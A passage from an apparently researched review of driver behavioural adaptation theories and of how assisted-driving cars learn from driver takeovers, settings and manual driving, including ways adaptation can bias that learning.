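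Ray Fuller, another psychologist, proposed that drivers hold difficulty steady instead. Difficulty depends on what the road demands and what the driver can do, so the same bend is harder in rain or after a bad night's sleep. Drivers control it mainly through speed. Fuller and two colleagues showed 40 people videos of roads at different speeds and asked how difficult they would find it to drive at each speed. The higher the speed, the more difficult they expected it to be.

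The oldest theory is that drivers hold a safety margin steady. It goes back to the remark about better brakes in Gibson and Crooks's *A theoretical field-analysis of automobile driving* (1938), which defines the margin as the ratio of the clear space ahead to the distance needed to stop. A driver who likes to have twice the stopping distance free wants 60 metres of clear road if the car needs 30 to stop. With brakes that stop it in 20, the same driver wants only 40 and can use the difference to go faster or follow more closely. Later researchers measured margins in seconds. In a simulator study by Van Winsum and Godthelp, people drove 60% faster in the gentlest curves than in the tightest, but their shortest time-to-line-crossing differed by only 14%.

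None of these experiments is enough to identify what drivers regulate. A regulated quantity should stay constant while the regulator works and vary when it cannot. For example, a thermostat keeps the temperature in a house about the same whatever the weather, but when the heating is switched off, the temperature changes with the weather. The number of windows stays the same in both cases, so constancy alone doesn't show that something is regulated. Taylor tested only for constancy, as did Van Winsum and Godthelp, while Fuller's group tested only whether ratings varied. Taylor admitted that skin conductance might have stayed constant because it had nothing to do with the risk of driving.

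### One experiment for all three theories

*What determines drivers' speed?* (Melman, Abbink and colleagues, 2018) applied both tests to all three quantities. Twenty-four people drove a simulated road three times, once choosing their own speed, once at a fixed 90 km/h and once at a fixed 130 km/h. Along the road, the lane was 2.0, 2.4, 2.8 or 3.6 metres wide. The free-speed drive corresponds to the heating being on, because drivers can slow down to make up for a narrow lane, which they can't do at a fixed speed.

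The researchers measured felt risk by skin conductance and the safety margin by time-to-line-crossing. To measure difficulty, they played a beep every 20 seconds, and drivers said how much effort the task took, from 0 to 10. They asked about effort because people in a pilot test had tended to judge the difficulty of the lane rather than their own experience.

When people could choose, they drove at 92 km/h on average in the narrowest lane and 148 km/h in the widest. So they clearly adapted. To find out what they had held steady, the researchers used a statistic called Kendall's W, which is 1 if all drivers' measurements rank the four lanes in the same order and 0 if there is no agreement at all. A regulated quantity should have a W near 0 at free speed, near 1 at each fixed speed, and near 1 when the two fixed speeds are compared. The overall score is the average of the last three values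 minus the first:

score = (W at 90 + W at 130 + W between 90 and 130) / 3 − W at free speed

A perfectly regulated quantity scores 1, and random numbers score about 0.

| Measure | Free speed | Fixed at 90 | Fixed at 130 | 90 against 130 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Self-rated effort | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| Time-to-line-crossing | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
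| Steering reversal rate | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.43 |

If drivers adjust their speed to hold a quantity steady, it should stay constant when they choose their speed and vary when the speed is fixed. Skin conductance stayed constant in both cases, even when people had to drive down the narrowest lane at 130 km/h and spent a quarter of the time outside it. Effort and time-to-line-crossing varied in both cases. When drivers chose their speed, they rated the widest lane as much easier than the narrowest, even though they drove over 50 km/h faster in it.

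These failures are stronger evidence against some of the three theories than others. Skin conductance is a poor measure of felt risk in a simulator, where nobody can get hurt, and turning the wheel may disturb the electrodes. The safety-margin theory was almost impossible to confirm, because drivers would have had to go 350 to 800 km/h in the widest lane to keep the same time-to-line-crossing as in the narrowest, and the car's top speed was 210 km/h.

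Kendall's W also doesn't measure the size of a difference, so it doesn't capture partial regulation. From the narrowest to the widest lane, effort ratings fell by 5.9 points at a fixed 90 km/h and 6.4 points at a fixed 130 km/h, but by only 4.7 when drivers chose their speed. Time-to-line-crossing rose by 3.7 seconds at 90 km/h and 2.9 seconds at 130 km/h, but by only 1.7 seconds when drivers chose their speed. By changing speed, drivers partly evened out the task's difficulty across lane widths.

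The steering reversal rate did best of the 12 measures the researchers scored. It is the number of times per second that the driver reverses the wheel by more than two degrees, and it indicates how hard someone is working at steering without relying on their own account. When drivers chose their own speed, the rate was 0.79 in the narrowest lane and between 0.61 and 0.63 in the other three. Drivers may therefore choose a speed at which they can steer at a comfortable pace. But they may not have had that aim, because people make more corrections when they drive faster and fewer when the lane is wider. If they speed up in wide lanes for any reason, the two effects partly cancel. The researchers had not set out to test this measure either, and they called for larger studies on real roads.

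In the 2017 guidance experiment, drivers did not hold their rate of steering reversals steady. They reversed the wheel 0.51 times per second with continuous guidance and 0.73 times without it, so they could have driven a good deal faster before steering as busily as they did unaided. Workload and time-to-line-crossing did not return to their unaided levels either. Drivers used part of the help to drive faster and kept the rest of the benefit, which a theory of strict homeostasis does not explain.

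Drivers can also adapt by gripping the wheel harder, which stiffens their arms against disturbances. *Towards Proactive Adaptive Vehicle Settings*, Melman's 2022 doctoral thesis, describes an experiment in which people met narrow stretches of road and could slow down or tighten their grip. How much they did of each varied from person to person, but each person's mix stayed much the same. A study that records only speed would miss drivers who mostly tighten their grip.

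### Objections to risk homeostasis

Of the three theories, Wilde's has drawn the most criticism, mainly for its claim about accident rates. If people always return to their target level of risk, safer cars and roads cannot lower the accident rate for long. Only changing the target can, and Wilde recommended doing so by rewarding safe behaviour.

O'Neill and Williams, who worked at IIHS, object in *Risk homeostasis hypothesis* that there is no mechanism for this. A thermostat measures the temperature and sends a signal to the furnace, but drivers do not know this year's accident rate, and no signal prompts each of them to be a little more reckless when it falls. O'Neill and Williams also point out that US road deaths per head fell by 26% between 1966 and 1987 and by another 18% in the years that followed, whereas Wilde saw no clear trend between 1927 and 1987.

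They accept that drivers sometimes respond to a safer car, and suggest that this happens when drivers can feel the difference. Better brakes and headlights change how driving feels, so people may well drive faster. Airbags make no difference until a crash, and drivers don't notice many other safety features, so there is no reason to expect these to change how people drive. This distinction is more useful than a general law because we can use it to tell which systems to worry about. Steering guidance is one of them, because drivers feel it in their hands the whole time.

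Another objection is that the theory can accommodate almost any result. In *Risk homeostasis theory*, Hoyes, Stanton and Taylor had 70 people drive a simulator in which the cars ahead moved either slowly or somewhat faster. The researchers regarded the faster condition as riskier because faster cars take longer to overtake. People made fewer risky overtakes and hit fewer vehicles in that condition, which the researchers reported as support for risk homeostasis. But people also drove faster and closer to the car in front. The researchers attributed the closer following to being stuck behind other cars and admitted that the higher speed worked against compensation. Drivers also overcompensated, since they had fewer collisions than in the safer condition, but the theory allows compensation to be too large or too small at first. Hoyes and colleagues concede that "any finding could have been reconciled"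 with the theory.

In Wilde's defence, his theory is about whole populations over years. People can also respond to danger by taking the train or staying at home, which no simulator experiment can capture. But this makes the theory even harder to test. Lewis-Evans (2012), in *Testing Models of Driver Behaviour*, recounts similar complaints from earlier reviewers, who found circular explanations in risk homeostasis and few testable hypotheses in theories of driver motivation generally. He also cites a count of more than 1,400 traffic psychology papers, only 15% of which used any recognisable theory.

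The weaker idea that drivers take felt risk into account survives these objections. What they rule out is that compensation is always complete.

### Good enough driving

Drivers may satisfice rather than try to hold anything at a particular level. To satisfice, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, is to accept an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. A satisficing driver has limits, such as a minimum distance from the edge of the lane, and does little as long as the car stays within them. Melman, Beckers and Abbink based the first remedy they proposed on this view of drivers.

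The lane-width experiment provides some evidence for this. At a fixed 90 km/h, drivers were on average 6 centimetres from the middle of the narrowest lane and 18 centimetres from the middle of the widest. They were evidently able to keep the car within a few centimetres of the centre but did so only when they had to, so staying in the middle was not their aim in itself.

Satisficing can also explain why drivers adapted only partially in the guidance experiment. Once they are going fast enough for their purposes, they have no reason to use the remaining help to go faster. Lane-edge guidance follows the same principle, since it acts only when the car is about to stray too far.

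Unless the limits are known in advance, this account can explain any behaviour after the fact. One way to look for them is to test whether people notice risk and difficulty all the time or only above some threshold, and Lewis-Evans designed several simulator experiments to do this. In a related study, ratings of difficulty rose with speed but not in a straight line, which is consistent with a threshold but also with other explanations.

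### Trust and experience

The theories so far were developed for drivers who do all the driving. When the car does part of it, drivers' beliefs about the car also matter. John Lee and Katrina See, who study how people work with machines, explain people's reliance on automation by their trust in it, which grows or shrinks as they experience how well it performs. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads to misuse of the system, and too little leads to disuse.

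This fits the changes in attention described earlier better than it fits the changes in speed. The Massachusetts drivers who began using their phones after a few weeks had by then seen the car hold its lane for hours, and they no longer learned anything unexpected by looking at the road.

However, experience is a poor guide to rare failures. Suppose a car mishandles one in every 2,000 long bends. After 1,000 such bends, about 61% of drivers will not have seen a failure (0.9995^1,000 ≈ 0.61). These drivers have good reason to trust the car but are still wrong about how reliable it is. A driver who happens to see a failure in the first week may trust the same car far less.

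Trust built up by experience cannot explain the results with fading guidance, because continuous and fading guidance were equally reliable below 125 km/h and people still drove at different speeds with the two. Melman and colleagues did not measure trust, but they expected it to matter over longer periods. Since trust in assistance systems grows over weeks or months, they thought the difference in speed might eventually become larger than the one they found.

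Trust also doesn't explain what people do with the attention or effort they save. The commuter stops watching the bends because she trusts the car, but she might then answer messages, drive faster or just enjoy the view.

### Adaptation as opportunism

A simpler possibility is that drivers use whatever advantage a car gives them. Melman, Tapus and colleagues (2022), in *Do sport modes cause behavioral adaptation?*, tested this idea against two others on a Renault test track. Many cars have a sport mode, which makes the accelerator more sensitive and the engine louder. One of the other ideas was that drivers go faster when they feel sporty, so sport mode should make them speed up. The other, which follows from risk homeostasis, was that drivers slow down when driving feels dangerous, so the noise might reduce their speed.

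Thirty-one Renault employees, nearly all of them men, drove the same car with five combinations of settings, without knowing which was active. The baseline was the car's ordinary eco mode. In another combination, the engine delivered more torque for the same pressure on the accelerator and the car stayed longer in low gears. A third amplified the sound of the engine through the loudspeakers, but the car responded as usual. The fourth combined both changes, and the fifth was nearly the full sport mode, which also changed the steering and suspension.

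With the sensitive accelerator, people pulled away harder, at 2.20 metres per second squared over the first five seconds compared with 1.92 in the baseline. They also came out of bends faster, but took the bends at the same speed, about 48 km/h. They pressed the pedal a third less, so the harder acceleration was not just the result of pressing it as usual. They rated the car as sportier but no more dangerous. The louder engine alone did not significantly change their speed, or how sporty or dangerous the car felt.

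The researchers concluded that adaptation is "functional and opportunistic". Drivers accelerated harder because it had become easier to reach the speed they wanted, but they did not become generally reckless. There is some doubt about the last point, because the share of time above the 110 km/h limit rose from 5.9% to 7.6% with the sensitive accelerator. The increase is statistically significant by the usual standard, but not by the stricter one the researchers had adopted because they made so many comparisons.

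We can learn less about felt danger from the experiment, because none of the settings made the car feel more dangerous. It therefore could not show how drivers would respond if one did. It does show that driving can change while felt danger stays the same, so felt danger cannot explain every adaptation. Another limitation is that the participants were mostly engineers and technicians, many of whom knew the track well, and an experimenter sat beside them.

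Opportunism explains why drivers went faster with continuous steering guidance. The guidance made fast driving easier, and people like to arrive sooner. Like every other account here, opportunism does not easily explain how drivers behaved with fading guidance. They averaged 106 km/h, though they could have gone nearly 20 km/h faster without losing any help.

In a thesis, Melman concludes from this work that theories based on drivers' feelings are insightful but impractical. Melman thinks that the state of the car and where it is being driven predict behaviour better, and that it is safer to measure how drivers adapt than to deduce it from a theory.

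### Predictions for a car that keeps changing

In the guidance, lane-width and sport-mode experiments, the system stayed the same throughout each drive, and the researchers usually told people what to expect or let them practise. A car that learns may behave differently after every update, but even in the Massachusetts trial, no driver experienced a software change. The predictions below about the commuter and her drifting car are therefore inferences from the theories.

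| Account | If an update improves the steering | If an update makes the drift worse |
|---|---|---|
| Constant felt risk | She watches less, provided that she feels safer | She watches more once the drift alarms her |
| Constant difficulty | Supervising becomes easier, so she takes up something else as well | She gives up other activities if supervising becomes harder |
| Constant safety margin | She tolerates more speed or closer traffic until her usual margin is back | She corrects the car as soon as it comes closer to the lorries than usual |
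| Satisficing | She changes little if the old steering was good enough | She does nothing until the drift exceeds her limit |
| Trust from experience | She watches as before at first, then gradually less | She relies on the car's old record until she notices failures |
| Opportunism | She changes only if she gains something, such as time for messages | She changes back only if the gain disappears |

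While the car controls its own speed, its driver has fewer ways to adapt than the people in the simulators. She can choose a higher speed setting, but mostly she can only be more or less attentive. Theories developed to explain how fast people drive may therefore predict her vigilance, though none of these experiments tested that.

The accounts differ most when the car changes slowly. Suppose a driver's car passes lorries at a distance of 70 centimetres on long bends, and each update brings it five centimetres closer. If she tries to keep a constant margin, she starts correcting the car after the first update or two. If she satisfices, accepting any gap of at least 40 centimetres, she lets six updates pass and takes over after the seventh. If she relies on trust, her response depends on whether she is still watching, which a long run of good driving makes less likely.

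A sudden change is a harder case for trust than for the other accounts. Software can change overnight, but trust takes weeks to adjust, so the most dangerous time should be just after an update that makes the car worse. An update that improves the car creates a milder form of the same problem, because the driver may keep taking over unnecessarily.

The results with fading guidance suggest that telling drivers about a limit can restrain them even if they seldom reach it. But those drivers had also felt the help disappear during practice. If an update adds a new weakness on long bends, the commuter gets no practice with it, and she gets a warning only if the manufacturer knows about the weakness and tells her.

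## How do cars learn from what their drivers do?

A car can learn from its driver when she drives it herself, takes over from the automation, or changes a setting such as the cruising speed. For example, a manufacturer may be able to discover that its car drifts on long bends from what drivers do there. Drivers don't explain their actions, so engineers have to decide what each one means before they train on it.

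| Signal | What the car can record | What engineers usually take it to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | Her steering, speed and distances with the automation off | She drives the way she wants the car to drive |
| Takeover | What the car was doing, when she stepped in and what she did next | The car had just made a mistake, her correction was right, and the rest of the drive was acceptable |
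| Changed setting | The speed or following gap she chose | She wants this value here, until she changes it again |

### Manual driving

Every trip with the automation off produces examples for imitation learning, so this data is easy to collect. But people seldom drive half out of their lane, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back. When a policy that copies these drivers makes a small error, it ends up in a position the recordings do not cover and makes a bigger error. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, note that the number of recordings such a policy needs grows with the square of the length of the drive, so a drive twice as long needs four times as many.

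People also may not want to be driven the way they drive. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had 15 students drive a simulator and return another day as passengers. Each student rode in an aggressive car, a defensive car, one that repeated another student's driving and one that repeated their own, without knowing which was which. Nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own on at least one of four tasks, and on average they preferred a more defensive one. On each task, at least 80% chose the style they thought was closest to their own, but about half of them were wrong about which one that was.

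*Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result from 32 people in a more realistic simulator with a moving cabin. On rural roads, people found a replay of their own driving less comfortable than a passive style, and trusted it less. The passive style cut corners only slightly, accelerated gently and moved well away from oncoming traffic, so we can't tell which of these features people liked. Only 18% clearly recognised their own driving.

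*User comfort and naturalness of automated driving* (Peng, Wei and Solernou, 2025), however, found that people felt more comfortable when the car's speed, smoothness and lane position were closer to their own. In *Should my vehicle drive as I do?*, 35 people compared their own style with four typical ones. Many liked their own, but not all did, and not in every situation.

These results can be reconciled. A driver who likes to leave a gap of 1.5 seconds may prefer a car that leaves 1.8 seconds to one that leaves either 1.5 or three. Similarity to the driver's own style would then make the car more comfortable, although an exact copy would not be the best choice. A replay of someone's driving also reproduces their mistakes. But all the participants in the three simulator studies were passengers, who did not have to supervise the car as the driver of a Level 2 car must. Having to supervise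 it could change what people want from the car.

### Changed settings

Settings avoid part of this problem because the driver chooses them for the automation. In *From Manual to Automated Driving*, Saljoqi, Orsini and colleagues (2025) offered drivers three following gaps for adaptive cruise control, and most chose a longer gap than they kept when driving manually. In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026) let 14 people adjust an automated car in a simulator. With their settings, the car drove more slowly and smoothly than they had when driving manually, and kept longer gaps. It also stayed closer to the middle of the lane, but people couldn't adjust lane position, so this probably reflects the software and not their preferences.

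Engineers can learn only a little from a driver's choice of setting, though. With three gaps to choose from, she can't tell the car to leave a longer gap in rain or behind lorries. She may also choose the longest gap because she doesn't trust the car to brake in time. Engineers who assumed she just liked long gaps would keep the gap long even after they had improved the brakes.

### From counting takeovers to learning from them

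Engineers can learn about particular moments from takeovers, which happen in situations the car's own driving has led to. The simplest way to use takeovers is to count them. In an early case, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues trained a small electric Renault to follow a lane on 250 metres of private road (*Learning to Drive in a Day*, 2018). The car earned a reward for moving forward, and each run ended when the safety driver took control, so the car scored best by driving as far as possible without a takeover. In the more successful version, it learned to drive the whole stretch after 11 training runs, which took about 15 minutes.

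The safety driver also had an "undo" command, which deleted runs that had ended for reasons other than bad driving, usually because somebody else wanted to use the road. Ordinary drivers have no such command. Kendall and colleagues saw two other weaknesses in their reward. A car that earns points only for distance might learn to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning across oncoming traffic. And as the car gets better, takeovers become rarer, so it has less to learn from.

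Expert Intervention Learning, the method that Spencer and colleagues developed, gets more out of each takeover by using its timing. It repeats four steps.

1. **Drive.** The car follows its current policy while an expert watches. When the driving is no longer good enough, the expert takes over, brings the car back to a good position and returns control.
2. **Label.** The program labels the car's driving as good, except for the last stretch before the takeover, which it labels as bad. It marks the expert's own actions as examples to follow.
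3. **Score.** A function Q gives every possible action in every situation a cost. Training adjusts Q so that good actions cost no more than a threshold B, bad actions cost more than B, and the expert's action costs less than any alternative in the same situation.
4. **Update.** The new policy always chooses the action with the lowest cost. The program adds the latest drive to all the earlier ones, and the car sets off again.

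During training, each action adds a penalty if its cost is on the wrong side of the threshold:

- for a good action: max(0, Q − B)
- for a bad action: max(0, B − Q)

Spencer and colleagues set B to 0. If Q gives an action a cost of −0.2 and the expert takes over just afterwards, the penalty is 0.2, and training raises the cost. If the expert does nothing, the penalty is zero and the cost stays low. Doing nothing therefore counts as evidence that the action was acceptable, even though the expert may not have been thinking about it.

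They tried this on a one-tenth-scale model car, which had to get round a sharp corner without hitting anything. It succeeded after 311 moments of expert control. A rival method that learned only from the expert's corrections needed 223, but its final policy steered much more jerkily because corrections are mostly sudden movements. With pure imitation, the car had still not learned to avoid collisions after 1,680 moments.

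Researchers also have to decide how far back the mistake goes. If the stretch marked as bad is too short, part of the mistake counts as good driving, and if it is too long, the car learns to avoid things it did well. Spencer and colleagues chose the last 15 time steps, or about three metres, mainly because the car planned that far ahead.

In one study, the researchers told their expert to be as consistent as possible. In a simulation, they varied how readily an artificial expert took over, and the car failed to learn when the expert almost never did. In a racing game, an expert that judged similar situations differently limited how well the car could drive. The researchers thought a novice human might have a similar effect.

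In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) state the usual assumptions that the human's actions are optimal, the actions the human interrupts are undesirable, and the actions the human leaves alone are compatible with what the human wants. But the researchers don't train their robots to copy the uninterrupted actions, which they consider unreliable. They give the human's actions a value of 1 and the interrupted ones −1, while an uninterrupted action gets a slightly reduced version of the best value available at the next moment. An uninterrupted action can therefore still score badly if it leads towards trouble.

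A person's correction may not be better than what the machine was doing. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots during training and tended to take over when a robot stopped making progress. Their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the person and the task. Drivers may well do better, since most people have practised steering a car far longer than a robot arm, but this is still a reason not to treat every correction as an example to copy. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) models how people decide when to step in, so that a policy can learn from their decisions to leave the robot alone as well as from their corrections.

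### The fast loop: a car that adjusts to one driver

In *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), mostly at Porsche, built a version of the fast loop that learns between trips. They started from a Level 1 function that controls only speed. It uses a map to slow down for bends and lower speed limits, and never exceeds the limit by itself. In earlier work, they had found that drivers took over mostly out of personal preference. Drivers also corrected the car at the same few places on their commute, but not at similar places elsewhere. The researchers therefore made the car learn a separate speed for each point on the road.

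They didn't want it simply to copy the driver, because people react late and then tend to overreact. The program corrects for lateness by stretching the takeover backwards along the road. If the takeover runs from position d₀ to position dₙ, each point d moves to

d′ = d − 0.5 × (dₙ − d)

The end stays where it is, and the beginning moves back by half the length of the takeover, up to a limit of three seconds' driving. The program then adjusts the speeds so that the stretched section joins smoothly onto the driving before it:

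v′ = v + Δv × (1 − (d′ − d₀′) / (dₙ − d₀′))

where d₀′ is the new starting point and Δv is the difference between the car's speed there and its speed when the driver stepped in. Finally, it takes the average of this speed and the one the car had planned, which corrects for overreaction, and smooths the result:

new speed = (planned speed + v′) / 2

Suppose a car slows down for a speed limit earlier than its driver likes. It is going 90 km/h at 70 metres and 84 km/h at 100 metres, where she presses the accelerator. She reaches 88 km/h at 130 metres and releases the pedal at 160. The program moves the start of her takeover back to 70 metres, where the car was going 6 km/h faster than when she pressed the pedal. This stretches the section she drove, so its midpoint moves from 130 metres to 115, and the speed recorded there rises by half the difference, from 88 to 91 km/h. The car's planned speed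 there was 81 km/h, so next time it will go 86, halfway between the two. If she again speeds up to 91, it will go 88.5 on the drive after that. Each repetition roughly halves the remaining gap between the car's speed and hers.

The program copies the driver's changes to the speed setting without averaging them, presumably because they are deliberate. Where she does nothing, it keeps the planned speed.

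For the test, 43 people who regularly used driver assistance drove a 4.5-kilometre road in a moving simulator. After two practice drives, they did three drives with the ordinary function and three with the learning one. They could correct the car on the first two drives of each set, and on the third they only experienced the result.

| | Ordinary function | Learning function |
|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction (1–5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
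| Satisfaction with the speed (1–5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Time under driver correction | 54.7% | 23.0% |
| of which with the pedals | 22.3% | 12.0% |
| of which with a changed speed setting | 39.8% | 12.4% |

The two kinds of correction could overlap, so their shares add up to more than the total. Of the 43 drivers, 34 were more satisfied with the learning function and six were less satisfied.

Everyone drove the ordinary function first, because the learning function needed their corrections to learn from. By the time they tried that one, they had driven the same road five times, and they may have felt more at ease or grown tired of correcting the car. They also knew that the functions adjusted to their preferences in some way, which could have raised their ratings. But corrections fell after a single round of learning, and familiarity would probably have reduced them more gradually.

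The drop in correction time is also partly due to how the researchers measured it. With the ordinary function, a changed speed setting counted as a correction for as long as it was active. Once the learning function had adopted the same setting, that setting no longer counted. Drivers did have less to do, but the satisfaction ratings are better evidence than the correction time that they liked the result.

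The learning function learned from everything drivers did, including accidental inputs. Those affected found it difficult and irritating to undo what it had learned, perhaps because each pedal correction removes only half of an error. Drivers complained most often that the car didn't show the reasons for its behaviour. It might display a limit of 70 km/h but drive faster or slower because of something they had done on an earlier drive. Schwager and colleagues recommend that a real car sort takeovers by cause and learn only from those a driver repeats at the same place over several drives.

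### The slow loop: an update for a whole fleet

In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained a driving policy on takeover logs from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. The cars' software turns camera and lidar data directly into a planned path for the next six seconds, and it updates the plan ten times a second. Each car saves data from 30 seconds before a takeover to 30 seconds after it. The researchers removed faulty recordings, which left 11,162 segments. Before this filtering, about a third of the takeovers concerned navigation, such as missing a turn, another third concerned lane changes, and over a fifth concerned obstacles.

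Ren and colleagues worked out what the car should have done before each takeover and trained the policy on that. They did this because a policy trained to reproduce the logs also learns drivers' mistakes. If a driver swerved late around a street cleaner, the policy learns to swerve late, and if the driver took over for no good reason, it learns to abandon a plan that was fine.

They first made a set of candidate paths for each moment. Some of these were the driver's own correction, started earlier:

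shifted path at time s = p(s + Δ) − p(Δ)

Here p(s) is the position the car actually reached s seconds later, and Δ is 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds. Subtracting p(Δ) makes the path begin where the car is now. If the driver began to swerve after three seconds, the five shifted paths begin the same swerve after 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 seconds. A swerve that fitted one stretch of road may not fit the stretch before it, and on a sharply curved ramp some of the shifted paths left the road. The other candidates were the car's own 32 plans and three random variations of each.

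A second program, the scorer, learned to rank the candidates. In uneventful driving, and after a takeover, it learned to prefer the candidate closest to what had really happened. In the six seconds before a takeover, this counted for only a tenth as much, and the scorer received an additional penalty:

penalty = ln(1 + e^(r − a))

where r is its score for the recorded path and a is a kind of average of its scores for the alternatives. If r is two points above a, the penalty is 2.13, and if it is two points below, 0.13. So the scorer learned to mark down whatever had led to a takeover, without anyone telling it which alternative was right.

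The researchers then replaced the recorded path as a training target only in those six seconds, and only if the best candidate scored clearly higher. This happened about a third of the time. When a driver took over late, the replacement can be an earlier version of the same correction. When the takeover was needless, it can be the car's original plan, which is still among the candidates. The two limits seem to have helped, because without them the program replaced far more targets and the updated car did slightly worse.

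To test the policies, the researchers used takeovers kept out of the training data to rebuild difficult scenes in a simulator, then had each policy drive through the scenes. A policy succeeded if it produced valid plans and hit nothing.

| Success rate | Before the update | Direct imitation | Shifted and scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 86.94% | 84.90% | 92.65% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 61.40% | 78.95% | 82.46% |
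| Passing an obstacle with traffic oncoming | 40.82% | 38.78% | 51.02% |
| Junctions | 67.72% | 74.07% | 77.25% |
| Left turns across traffic | 42.55% | 63.83% | 72.34% |
| All 587 cases | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |

The car managed 416 of the 587 cases before the update, 442 after direct imitation, and 479 with the new method. Even imperfect takeovers were therefore worth learning from, and correcting their timing more than doubled the gain. But the other vehicles in the simulator followed their recorded paths whatever the car did, so they couldn't make room for it or react aggressively to it. The scenes also all came from takeovers, so these figures don't measure whether ordinary driving stayed as good or whether drivers would take over less.

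For uneventful driving, the method keeps the recorded path as the target, so the policy learns to repeat what it did. Suppose the commuter's car drifts towards the lorries and she doesn't correct it, then 20 seconds later she takes over because the car is about to miss her exit. The program looks for a better way to reach the exit, but treats the drift as an example of good driving.

### What production cars are known to learn from

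According to Schwager and colleagues, the ordinary version of their function, which works like the one in production cars, does not store corrections, so drivers have to repeat them on every trip. The learning version exists only in the simulator.

The cars that Ren and colleagues describe record takeovers automatically, and engineers have retrained a driving policy on the recordings. One of the lead researchers is affiliated with Changan, a Chinese carmaker. Ren and colleagues do not disclose how many of the takeovers came from customers and how many from professional safety testers, who are probably more watchful. They say a manufacturer could send the retrained policy to production cars, but they do not say that customers have received it. Neither paper covers what other manufacturers train on.

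The way these cars collect data also limits what their makers can learn. The car saves a recording only when the driver takes over, so engineers see an uncorrected error only if it happens within 30 seconds of something a driver did correct.

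## How can driver adaptation lead the car to learn the wrong behaviour?

When engineers train a car on takeovers, they treat drivers' reactions as evidence of how well it drives. But the car changes how drivers react. A driver may grow complacent and correct it less, use its help to drive faster, or get so annoyed that she switches it off.

There are at least four ways this could make the car worse, and none of them requires a careless engineer or a reckless driver.

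### Silence counts as approval

As the commuter comes to trust her car, she corrects fewer of its drifts, and training treats the ones she misses as acceptable driving. The fault is realistic, since IIHS warns that Level 2 cars can abruptly drift out of their lane.

*Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024) found that people supervising a robot trusted it more after it succeeded and less after it failed. *When To Seek Help* (2024) found that most people supervising a robot were more likely to step in when their trust was low, especially if the task was difficult. Together, these results suggest that people will step in less after a run of successes.

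A driver who watches less may also correct the car later. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) found in simulations that policies learned less from late corrections than from prompt ones, because late corrections are worse examples of how to avoid the error. The paper's method does better by estimating which situations lead to a correction, but it needs some information about how late the corrections were. With real drivers, that delay may grow as they relax.

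The following numbers are an illustration, not measurements. Let *u* be the number of true errors the car makes per 1,000 km, and *q* the driver's vigilance, or the share of them that she corrects. Then

logged takeovers: r = q × u

uncaught errors: (1 − q) × u

Suppose a developer accepts one takeover per 1,000 km. If drivers take over less often than that, the developer concludes that the car is too timid and makes it more assertive, for example by letting it pull out into smaller gaps.

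| Per 1,000 km | Vigilance | True errors | Logged takeovers | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The driver is watchful | 0.90 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| She relaxes, same software | 0.45 | 1.11 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| The developer makes the car more assertive | 0.45 | 2.22 | 1.00 | 1.22 |

The log looks the same at the end as at the start, but the car makes twice as many errors, and eleven times as many errors go uncaught. About half of the added danger comes from the driver relaxing, and the other half from the developer mistaking the driver's relaxation for an improvement in the car.

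Safety engineers already calculate the rate of uncaught errors in test cars. In *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Osyk (2019) multiply the rate at which the car fails by the rate at which its human supervisor fails to deal with the failure. They warn that supervising gets harder as the car improves. This problem is probably worse for commuters than for test drivers, whose job is to watch the car.

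In real logs, some errors are easier to notice than others, and drivers also take over when the car has done nothing wrong. The bias may even favour assertive driving. In *Q-OIL*, people tended to step in when a robot stalled. If drivers likewise correct hesitation more quickly than boldness, training on their takeovers will make the car bolder even if their vigilance never changes.

### The car gradually replaces the driver

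Melman and colleagues worry that if a car is scored on how well it and its driver perform together, it will make up for whatever the driver stops doing. The driver would then feel even better supported and do even less.

Suppose a road requires ten steering corrections per kilometre, and the car makes four and the driver six. She relaxes and makes only four, so the car begins to wander. After an update, the car makes six and the score recovers. After a few more rounds of this, the car makes nearly all ten. The car may really have become better at steering on this road. But on a road outside its operational design domain, it needs the driver's help, and she has got out of the habit of giving it.

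There is some evidence that drivers adapt to automation. In the steering-guidance experiment, people drove 7.6 km/h faster with continuous help. People also use automation to make up for their weaknesses. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* (2026) describes a 72-year-old Tesla owner who struggles to see at night and says that her car stopped her from hitting a pedestrian. That is a benefit, but if such drivers start making trips they would otherwise have avoided, they will rely on the car when they are least able to correct it.

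There is no comparable evidence for the car's half, since the guidance in the experiment didn't learn.

### Drivers who dislike the car drop out of the data

Some drivers will dislike how the car drives, and many of them will use it less. The logs then come mainly from people who like it or can put up with it. These people take over less often, so the car appears to have improved. Engineers train the next version on how these people drive and react, which may make it even less suitable for the drivers who disliked the current one.

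Suppose 500 tolerant drivers each take over 0.5 times per 1,000 km, and 500 annoyed drivers each take over 1.5 times. If they all drive the same distance, the average is 1.0. If 400 of the annoyed drivers then stop using the system, the average falls to 0.67, although the software is the same and nobody has become less watchful.

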